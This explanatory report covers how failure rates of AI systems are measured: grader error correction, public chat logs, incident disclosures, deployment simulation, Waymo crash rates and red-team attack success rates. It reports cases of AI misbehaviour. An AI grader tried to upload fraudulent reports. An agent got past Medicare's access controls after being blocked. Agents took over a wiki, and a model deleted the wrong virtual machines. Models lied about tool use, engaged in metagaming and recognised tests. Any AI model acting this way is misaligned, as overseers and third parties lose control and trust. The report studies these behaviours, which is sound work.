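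If the error rates are known, the retailer can correct for them. Let θ be the true failure rate, *s* the grader's sensitivity and *f* its false-flag rate. The share of conversations that the grader flags is then

*p* = *s*θ + *f*(1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In the example, *p* is 0.00109, *f* is 0.001 and *s* is 0.9, which gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978), who devised it for medical screening, where a test for a rare disease has the same problem.

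The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of *f*, the false-flag rate. If the retailer estimates *f* at 0.09% when it is really 0.1%, the formula gives a failure rate of 2.1 in 10,000, twice the true rate. An estimate of 0.11% gives a failure rate below zero.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. For *n* graded conversations, and a calibration set in which people have labelled *m*₀ good conversations and *m*₁ failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

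[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + θ² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* − *f*)².

More AI grading shrinks only the first term. When failures are rare, θ² is very small, so the second term dominates and nearly all the human labelling should go to good conversations. Lee and colleagues propose a small pilot to determine how to divide the labelling.

In one of the paper's examples, where the grader has error rates of 10% and 30%, about 200 human labels narrow the interval to less than ten percentage points. That may be narrow enough for a benchmark score, but ten percentage points is a thousand times the refund agent's limit. To measure a false-flag rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to label about 384,000 good conversations, and the interval for the agent's failure rate would still run from zero to about 2 in 10,000. If they instead labelled 384,000 random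 conversations without the grader, they would find about 38 failures and could put the rate between 0.7 and 1.4 in 10,000.

It takes less work to have people recheck only what the grader flags. At two minutes each, rechecking 1,090 flags takes 36 hours and identifies the 90 real failures among them. The retailer still has to adjust for the failures the grader missed. If the grader catches 90 of 100 known failures in a separate test, dividing the 90 real failures by 0.9 gives an estimated 100 failures per million, with an interval of about 80 to 124. The weak point is the set of known failures, because people probably noticed them for being obvious, and a grader that catches 90% of obvious failures may catch a much smaller share of subtle ones.

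Lee and colleagues show that the corrected estimate remains unbiased even if the calibration set has a different share of failures from live traffic, so testers can include many more failures than they would meet by chance. But the grader must make errors at the same rates on the calibration set and live traffic, which may not hold if it shares a blind spot with the model it grades. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge a related danger when an OpenAI model grades other OpenAI models, although switching to a different OpenAI grader barely changed their ranking of 15 models. A grader can also misbehave. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that an AI grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its evaluation findings, in a case that OpenAI dated to 6 October 2026.

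### Failures in public chat logs

WildChat is a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, which outsiders can study even though they can't sample ChatGPT's private traffic. Users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) took a sample of the English conversations, excluded those classed as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and set aside 28,141 that had ended in an immediate refusal. That left 168,563 conversations, mostly with GPT-4.

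A Claude Sonnet model then labelled each conversation with any of 28 tags, such as false confidence, repetition or a correction by the user. The tag "goal failure", which marked a significant failure to do what the user wanted, applied to 29,640 conversations (18%). In 78% of these, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, so a company that looked only for complaints and corrections would have missed them.

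The 78% figure overstates how often people overlook a failure, though. Nearly two-thirds of the conversations had only one user message, so those users had no chance to complain in the chat. Among longer conversations, the figure was 54.7%. The most common hidden failure was drift, where the model addressed a related goal instead of the user's. Confident wrong answers that the user seemed to accept were also common. Software developers were more likely than most users to object when something went wrong, probably because code that doesn't run is easy to notice.

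Potts and Sudhof tuned the grader over three rounds against 60 conversations they had reviewed by hand. Each then read 100 conversations alongside the grader's analysis, and they judged its labels to be good. People who can see a label tend to agree with it, so this is weaker evidence than independent labelling.

The researchers also had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, re-analyse 1,044 of the failures. It confirmed 93% and found another 2% plausible, which suggests that few of the flags were false. But the second model saw only flagged conversations, so its results can't be used to estimate how many failures the first model missed. The researchers had tuned the tags to leave out doubtful cases. If about 5% of the flags were wrong and the first model caught 80% of real failures, the true rate would be about 21%.

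The re-analysis was mainly meant to find out whether better models would remove these failures. Opus attributed 58% of them primarily to the interaction, meaning how the model behaved in the exchange, and another 33% to a substantial mix of interaction and lack of ability. Together these make up the study's headline figure of 91%. Opus attributed only 7% primarily to a lack of ability. In 79% of the failures, the model answered when it could have asked what the user meant.

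Opus also judged that 94% of the failures would probably or definitely persist with a more capable model, but "definitely" accounted for only 4%. These are one model's judgments about conversations with GPT-4. Developers can also train a model to ask more questions without making it more capable. Running newer models on the same requests would be a better test, as Potts and Sudhof suggest.

One study estimates that even a 1% failure rate would mean 26 million failures a day, which is 1% of the 2.6 billion messages that people sent ChatGPT daily in June 2025. But the study counts failed conversations, and a conversation can contain several messages. At five messages each, 1% of conversations would be 5.2 million a day, which is still large but only a fifth of the study's estimate.

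### Searching for unknown problems

A grader that checks for 19 kinds of failure will usually miss any other kind. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a search at OpenAI that doesn't need a list of failures. AI graders look for conversations where the user's mood worsens, then assess whether something ChatGPT did could have caused the change. Other models group the results into themes.

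One user asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT wrote one that removed entire rows, and didn't ask whether the user wanted that. The mistake became obvious only when the user ran the macro and complained of losing everything. In another conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, while the user waited for hours.

Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec. Violations are therefore easier to find in these conversations, but most probably occur in others. If the mood worsened in 5% of conversations, those would contain only about a tenth of all violations. Mood is also an unreliable sign of a violation, since a customer may be angry about a correct refusal or happy with a refund that the policy forbids.

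Sheahan checked the graders against severity labels from human experts and found that GPT-5 agreed with the experts more than the older o3 and o1 models did. The test set deliberately contained more problems than live traffic does, which makes false alarms look less important. If half the conversations in a test set are failures, about 99.9% of those flagged by the grader in the refund example will be real failures. In live use, with one failure in 10,000 conversations, about 8% of the flagged conversations will be.

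This method is therefore useful for adding entries to a specification. Once the retailer knows that its agent promises refunds "within the hour" when they take three days, it can define that as a failure and count how often it happens in a random sample.

### Rates that developers publish

Developers publish few failure rates based on live use. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is an exception. It reports deception in 2.1% of responses from GPT-5's reasoning version, compared with 4.8% for o3, on conversations representative of ChatGPT traffic. An AI monitor decided which responses were deceptive, such as those claiming an action that the model's reasoning text showed it hadn't taken.

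Grading errors matter less at these rates, but they still affect the comparison. If the monitor caught 85% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones, the true rates would be about 1.3% for GPT-5 and 4.5% for o3, a larger improvement than the measured one. If the monitor wrongly flagged o3's honest responses more often than GPT-5's, the improvement would be smaller.

The rates that Sheahan and Carroll use cover five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, and span four orders of magnitude across categories. They apply to the system as people use it, including its safeguards. But OpenAI can't release the private conversations the rates are based on, so nobody outside the company can regrade a sample.

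### Incidents without a denominator

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI committed in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* to investigate and disclose cases in which its models misbehaved. By 16 October it had published 19 cases. Most had happened in May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

An OpenAI agent working on a research task got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. According to The Indian Express' *From Australia’s Medicare to US government websites*, the portal blocked the agent, which then tried other routes until one worked. Officials found no evidence that it had reached anyone's personal Medicare information. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, reports that OpenAI didn't know about the breach for months and that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese,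 called the situation "obviously unacceptable".

A single case proves that a failure is possible, and a detailed account can show how it happened. One agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The question of whether this was ethical came up several times in its reasoning text. The task's automated grader marked some of the agent's responses as correct, so training may have rewarded the behaviour. OpenAI has since improved its grading and blocked models from accessing the live internet during training and evaluation.

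Commenting on the Medicare case, Chetan Arora, a software engineering researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express that companies should treat it as a warning when an agent is denied access and tries again another way. Even without knowing how often this happens, the retailer could alert staff whenever the payment tool rejects a refund and the agent tries to send the money another way.

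Nobody can calculate a failure rate from 19 cases without knowing how many times the agents could have failed. Nineteen failures would be alarming in 10,000 agent runs, but in a billion runs they would be a better record than most software has. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI warned that the reports are not evidence of how often its models misbehave and do not include every known case.

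The number of incidents is uncertain too. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over what he counts as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI has also alerted dozens of institutions that its agents tried to access or interfere with their websites, which could be counted as one incident or dozens. Earlier, the company chose not to disclose that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, because it didn't consider this a security incident. The period the incidents cover is also unclear. Forlini dates the earliest of the 19 cases to January 2026, but CNA reported that one of the first six went back to October 2025.

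The count also can't show whether the agents' behavior is improving. The 19 cases peaked in May and June and then declined, which could mean that OpenAI's new controls worked or that it hasn't yet found the later cases. Three of the four cases OpenAI added in mid-October happened in June, but the company learned of them only in August or September. OpenAI has also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, so it may now find more cases even if its agents misbehave less.

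OpenAI could fix much of this by publishing the number of agent runs, how many had internet access and how many its monitors checked. It should count training, testing and customer use separately, because several of the published cases happened in training or testing. A failure rate for those runs would not apply to customers, who use different models under different restrictions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) already treats monitoring of training and of internal use as separate sources of evidence.

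Public incident databases count reported failures but don't measure how much people use AI, so they can't show a failure rate. The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects reports that the public submits, mostly from the news. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The rise could reflect more failures, more use or more interest from journalists. ChatGPT's daily messages, for example, grew almost sixfold in the year to June 2025. If incidents had quadrupled over the same period, the number per message would have fallen by about 30%.

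The databases also over-represent failures that make good stories. A chatbot that insults a customer may appear in newspapers around the world, whereas a thousand slightly wrong tax answers will probably go unreported. People writing a specification can still use the databases to find kinds of harm they hadn't considered.

### Automated vehicles

Automated vehicles have some of the best failure-rate data of any AI system in public use, because companies know how far their cars have driven and people tend to notice crashes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published its crashes and mileage. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, compares crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with human crash rates in the same areas.

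| Type of crash | Waymo's rate per mile compared with the human benchmark |
|---|---|
| Injury to a pedestrian | 92% lower |
| Injury to a cyclist | 82% lower |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at an intersection | 96% lower |
| Suspected serious injury or worse, all types | 85% lower |

The main disputes are about the human crash rates used for comparison. Waymo has to report even minor crashes to federal regulators, but human drivers often don't call the police. The US road safety regulator estimates that about 32% of injury crashes never reach police records, and Waymo's researchers raise the human benchmark for injury crashes to allow for this. Without that adjustment, a 92% reduction would become 88%, which is still a large advantage.

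Critics also object that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses the point about old cars by including a separate comparison with drivers of recent models. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had two insurance claims for bodily injury, compared with 26 expected from the general human baseline. It had about 90% fewer claims than expected for drivers of recent models. Neither comparison isolates sober, attentive drivers in new cars.

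Waymo's cars also drive some miles empty, between passengers, when fewer people are at risk in a crash. This could lower the injury rate for collisions between vehicles, but it can't explain the results for pedestrians and cyclists.

Counts of the worst outcomes are still small. An 85% reduction might mean two serious crashes instead of the 13 expected at the benchmark rate. With counts that low, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 44% and 98% because of chance alone. At the death rate RAND used in its calculation, human drivers would have had about 0.6 deaths over Waymo's 56.7 million miles, which is too few to show whether Waymo's cars prevent deaths.

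Other companies' figures are harder to interpret. Federal rules require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles but not the miles they drive, so the public crash records alone aren't enough to calculate a rate. Tesla publishes miles per crash for its driver-assistance software, but drivers have used it mostly on motorways, where crashes are less frequent per mile than on city streets. Comparing Tesla's figure with the national average for all roads therefore makes the software look safer than a comparison on similar roads would.

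Waymo also updated its software during the 56.7 million miles, so its crash rate is an average over many versions. If any change voided the result, as it does for the refund agent, Waymo would never drive far enough on one version to have a valid rate. Regulators who want to use the figure need a looser rule, such as accepting earlier miles unless an update changes how the car detects or responds to other road users. They also need someone other than Waymo to decide which updates do that.

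## Forecasting failure rates before release

A failure rate measured in live use is known only after people have encountered the failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a way to estimate the rate earlier. Their method, deployment simulation, gives a new model real conversations that people had with the previous one. They tested it with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

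### Replaying old conversations

Suppose the retailer wants to put a new model inside its refund agent. Deployment simulation would take five steps:

1. Pick customer messages at random from recent conversations, and delete everything that came after each one.
2. Give the new model what remains and let it write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to live use.
3. Search the replies for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
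4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the grader's instructions for each kind, and count. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and publish how far off the forecast was.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation, because the customer's next message answered the old model and might make no sense after a different reply. In early experiments, simulating longer exchanges did not noticeably improve the forecasts. The resulting failure rates are per reply, but the refund agent's limit is per conversation. If a typical conversation has ten replies and any of them could contain the failure, a limit of 1 in 10,000 conversations becomes about 1 in 100,000 replies. To support that limit by the rule of three, the retailer would have to replay 300,000 messages without a failure.

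Freezing the graders stops a developer from redefining failure after seeing the real results. But the same grader produces both the forecast and the measured rate, so the two can match exactly and still be wrong.

Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 categories of failure for GPT-5.4. Eleven were kinds of forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool. They left out business accounts, coding traffic and chats with attached files, so the forecasts apply only to the rest of ChatGPT's traffic.

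### Predicting the direction of change

The simplest forecast is whether a failure will become more or less common. OpenAI usually judges this from difficult prompts, which are real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Among failures whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for difficult prompts. These cases span three model changes. They cover only forbidden content, because OpenAI has no difficult prompts for the other categories. Across all categories, simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of changes that large.

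The gap between the methods is smaller than these figures suggest. Three of the six wrong predictions from difficult prompts concerned extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test predicted no change each time. Without extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and difficult prompts in 7. The threshold of 1.5 also applies to the actual change, which nobody knows before release. When Williams and colleagues counted every change, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and difficult prompts in 16. A new simulation forecast should therefore get the direction right about 74% of the time, although the mistakes will mostly concern small changes.

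Results on difficult prompts can mislead because a model can get worse at them while getting better at ordinary prompts, which are far more numerous. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures involving help with violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the difficult prompts, while the real rate fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies. The simulation had predicted a fall from 26 to 14.

### Predicting the rate

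OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Forecast and real rates were also strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but some failures are a hundred times as common as others, so roughly knowing which ones are common is enough to get a high correlation.

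Assuming that the old rate will not change is a harder baseline to beat. Williams and colleagues publicly registered a test of simulation against this baseline before they looked at GPT-5.4's results, and simulation did not pass. Its forecast was closer to the actual rate than the old rate was in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (*p* = 0.66). These are six of the categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

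| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The score measures how improbable the observed counts would be if the forecast were right, so large errors on common failures worsen it the most. Simulation predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose by a fifth. Without that category, simulation would have had the better average. But its score would have been much worse if it had not correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple.

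Simulation came closer to the actual rate than assuming no change did in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5. It came closer in only 3 of the other 9, where the rate changed less, so assuming no change works well. The first result matters more because a developer mainly needs warning of large changes, but the developer can't tell before release which categories will change that much.

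The timing also weakens the evidence. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, it improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. Nobody could have fitted the revised forecasts to the outcome, but they came too late to inform the release. The March forecasts did not clearly beat either the old rates (*p* = 0.64) or estimates from difficult prompts (*p* = 0.13). In the final analysis, simulation did beat the estimates from difficult prompts (*p* = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation because, after seeing the results, they had corrected an error that had weakened those estimates.

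### The 21-fold error

OpenAI calls it calculator hacking when a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

A forecast can go wrong because people send the new model different messages or because the simulation doesn't reproduce live conditions. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay openings from its own real conversations. Since the model and the users' messages were the same, any remaining gap had to come from the simulated conditions, which accounted for most of the forecast error for calculator hacking. With perfectly simulated conditions, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause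 was running the model through different software from the one that serves ChatGPT's users, a problem they have since fixed.

A developer can run a version of this check before release, using the old model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was 1.2-fold for forbidden content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI now also compares the new model's simulated rate with the old model's, so that a bias affecting both largely cancels out. Neither step would catch an error that affects only the new model, for example because it relies on a tool the old one rarely used. Until such errors become rare, a forecast of 1 in 20,000 would not be enough for a retailer whose limit is 1 in 10,000.

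Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that simulation can reveal unknown failures. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.1's release in retrospect, their automated search found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. But this is one fairly common failure, and the search might well miss rarer or subtler ones. For GPT-5.4, the team found no new kind of failure in about 700,000 real conversations. It concludes that no new kind is more common than about 3 in 100,000, assuming its search catches everything that appears at least ten times.

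### Whether models recognise the test

Replayed conversations may also avoid evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues showed complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also used monitors to search GPT-5.2's reasoning text for remarks about being tested for alignment and for reasoning about how it would be graded or overseen, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

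| Source of conversations | Labelled a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Maths and coding tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

Good results on conventional tests are therefore open to doubt, because the model could have recognised almost all of them.

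However, the 99 to 100% figures don't prove that GPT-5.2 behaved differently in those tests. The detector was asked a direct question and relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style wording or a request for a file called solution.py. GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested far less often while doing the tasks. Nearly all the mentions in the scheming tests came from one test, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, where the rate was 44%. In 13 of the other 14, it was 4% or less. To show that recognition changes behaviour, researchers would have to run the same task with and without the clues and compare the results. OpenAI does say, in a separate post on situational awareness, that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

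### Using public conversations

Outsiders who can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations can use the public ones in WildChat instead. Williams and colleagues had three models write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations. On average, the resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

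Some forecasts missed by much more than the average. Sheahan and Carroll ran the comparison on five models and found that the range covering 95% of WildChat forecasts included errors of up to about elevenfold. The six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools, had errors about 37 times as large as the others. This is unsurprising given that two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations have at most two user messages and 3% consist of a single greeting.

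Outsiders usually lack the model's reasoning text. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold in Williams and colleagues' tests, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found a similarly small rise, from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Public data also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge replies from 15 models made by four developers. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates scenarios to provoke serious misconduct, and their ranking by GPT-5.4's judgments was almost identical to their ranking by Petri. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because ordinary chats reveal something about serious misconduct or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults.

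An outsider still can't check a WildChat forecast against the real rate. The error figures above come from OpenAI's models, and WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations, so the method may work less well for other companies' models. Outsiders also can't make a forecast without pre-release access to the model.

### Agents that change their surroundings

A chatbot's reply can be replayed safely, but an unreleased agent acting on live systems could delete files or send money, causing the harm the forecast is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore uses a second model to simulate each tool's responses. For internal coding tasks done with Codex, it gives this simulator the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

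Williams and colleagues tested how realistic the simulated runs were by showing a judge model a real run and a simulated one and asking which was real. With all these aids, the judge picked the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without them, it did so 11.6% of the time. In later tests with newer models, a newer judge picked the simulated run about 42% of the time.

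OpenAI used this method to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5. It predicted an increase in severe misbehaviour from GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one internal case, a user approved the deletion of three virtual machines, and when the model couldn't find them, it cleared out three others. Monitoring of internal use showed an increase similar to the prediction. However, some of the replayed tasks came from early use of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the prediction was not purely a forecast.

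OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Neither received a flag at the highest level, which covers misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan. By the rule of three, zero flags is compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 18,000 tasks, even if the monitor misses nothing.

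But Astra seems to have noticed the simulation more often than GPT-5.2 did in chat. Its reasoning text showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. Excluding those tasks helps only if models write down their suspicions, and the same system card reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning text. The lower count is encouraging but weaker evidence than the chat results, where simulated and real conversations looked alike on every measure.

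### Rare failures and new uses

Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it, and reaching a 95% chance would take 30 million conversations. If ChatGPT's 2.6 billion daily messages in mid-2025 came in conversations of five messages each, such a failure would occur about 52 times a day. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and that it still needs red teaming for rare, severe failures. Rare-event methods such as importance sampling might make it possible to measure rarer failures.

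Replaying more conversations doesn't help with requests nobody has made yet. If the retailer gives its agent a new tool for changing delivery addresses, few old chats will lead the agent to use it, and none will contain the tricks fraudsters later devise to exploit it. Traffic also changes without new tools. In the typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week within a release than from one release to the next, although OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain part of this. The researchers now think using only the most recent conversations would have improved their forecasts.

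Developers can use simulated customers to test an agent on requests that real customers haven't made. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank does this for its card-service agents. One model plays the customers, and the tools that would change anything return made-up results. Across four released versions of one agent, simulated and real failure scores had a correlation of 0.74. With only four versions, unrelated scores would correlate at least that strongly about 13% of the time. The simulated scores put the best and worst versions in the right place but swapped the middle two. The simulated customers also wrote too much. Only 22% of them wrote 50 words or fewer in a conversation, compared with 89% of real customers.

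Nubank uses the simulation to decide which versions to try on real customers, not to predict rates, which would take more accuracy. One candidate model failed a check on retrieving information in 35% of simulated conversations, against 2% for the existing model, so engineers worked on that weakness before the live trial. In the trial, the share of customers who finished without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points. Two of the paper's authors work for the company that makes the simulator, but the live trial measured real customers' behaviour. Simulated tools and customers can't show whether a refund reaches the right account, so the retailer would still have to test its payment system separately.

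### Checking the forecasts

OpenAI chooses the categories, writes the graders, makes the forecasts and keeps the conversations that could prove the forecasts wrong. Registering the forecasts publicly prevents some kinds of self-deception, but it leaves errors that only insiders can find. The team registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000, then found that it was 267.7 and corrected it. The error had made the old rates look like a worse guide than they were, which favoured simulation.

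Forecasts are useful as evidence only if someone later compares them with the real rates. OpenAI published estimates for GPT-5.5 before its release, then said it could not make a fair comparison because it had since changed the simulation so much. It says it will prioritize making such comparisons possible in future. Its forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol are specific enough to check, including 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies and a 40% rise in forbidden sexual content. A customer who relies on such forecasts could ask the supplier to keep the old simulation and graders running until it has published the comparison.

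## What red-team results can show

Red teams invent new attacks because replayed conversations can't show how a system will cope with attacks nobody has tried on it yet. They mostly look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each.

### Experts, crowds and automated search

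An expert team studies one system closely, produces a few detailed findings and records how long each one took. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with roughly 100 staff, has such a team. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused at first but eventually gave them a recipe. Expert teams may also get help that a criminal wouldn't. For example, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its biosecurity safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning text of its safety monitors.

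Open competitions produce far more attempts, but their quality varies widely. Gray Swan, which builds red-teaming tools, ran one with $171,800 in prizes, and AISI helped to fund and judge it. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, 1.8 million attempts on 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, and every model was vulnerable.

A bounty usually gives a yes-or-no result. OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first participant to find a single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten forbidden questions about biology and chemistry. Participants had to be invited and sign a non-disclosure agreement covering everything they found, so outsiders learn only what OpenAI decides to publish.

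In automated search, software generates the attacks, often with another AI model. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100, a common AI chip, to search for universal jailbreaks. Automated attacks are easy to repeat on the next version of a model, but a search may miss kinds of attack that its designers didn't think of.

### What an attack success rate measures

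A successful attack proves that a failure is possible. The attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour, is much harder to interpret. In the Gray Swan competition, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but this doesn't estimate how often failures occur in ordinary use, because contestants were trying to cause them.

The failure rate in use can also be higher than the red team's success rate. Suppose a red team gets the refund agent to make an unauthorised refund once in 1,000 attempts, and the trick then spreads among fraudsters, who use it in 10 of the retailer's 2,000 daily chats. If it works every time, the agent will make an unauthorised refund in one conversation in 200, 50 times the limit in its specification.

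Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the evidence often doesn't support the model rankings people base on attack success rates. They liken these rankings to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. An attack success rate estimates a probability that depends on what the attackers were trying to obtain, how many attempts they had, and what counted as success. Two rates are comparable only if the probabilities they estimate are comparable and the tests measured both accurately.

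#### Attempt budgets

If each attack on a system has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A tester could report either figure as the system's attack success rate.

Earlier researchers put 160 supposedly harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat once each, without a jailbreak, and reported that it complied with 31% of them. When Chouldechova and colleagues made each request 50 times, the model complied at least once for 83% of them. The two experiments used different model settings and graders, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole difference. But the best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier study succeeded on 88% of requests, with about 50 attempts at each, so it may have worked little better than repeating the request without a jailbreak.

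In another published comparison, a new attack method scored 89% and an established one 31%. The new method had 392 attempts at each request, and the established one was scored on a single answer.

Readers can't convert a success rate from one number of attempts to another without knowing how the successes are distributed across requests. Two refund agents might each approve 5% of fraudulent schemes on the first attempt. If every scheme has a 5% chance of working on the first agent each time, 92% of them will have worked at least once after 50 attempts at each. If 5% of schemes always work on the second agent and the rest never do, its rate will still be 5%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they varied Llama 2's settings. The success rate on one attempt mostly stayed near 20%, while the rate over 49 attempts rose because more requests gained a small chance of success.

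#### Goals and graders

Some of the 160 requests were not harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for political requests that OpenAI's policy supposedly prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one of the ten political requests was clearly prohibited, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

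The choice of requests can also favour one model over another. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. But OpenAI used attacker models to write the test prompts specifically to break earlier GPT models, and it warns in its system card that older models score lower for that reason. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that wasn't used to generate Astra's training data. That helps show that Astra hadn't just memorised the attacks, but it doesn't remove the bias against the older models.

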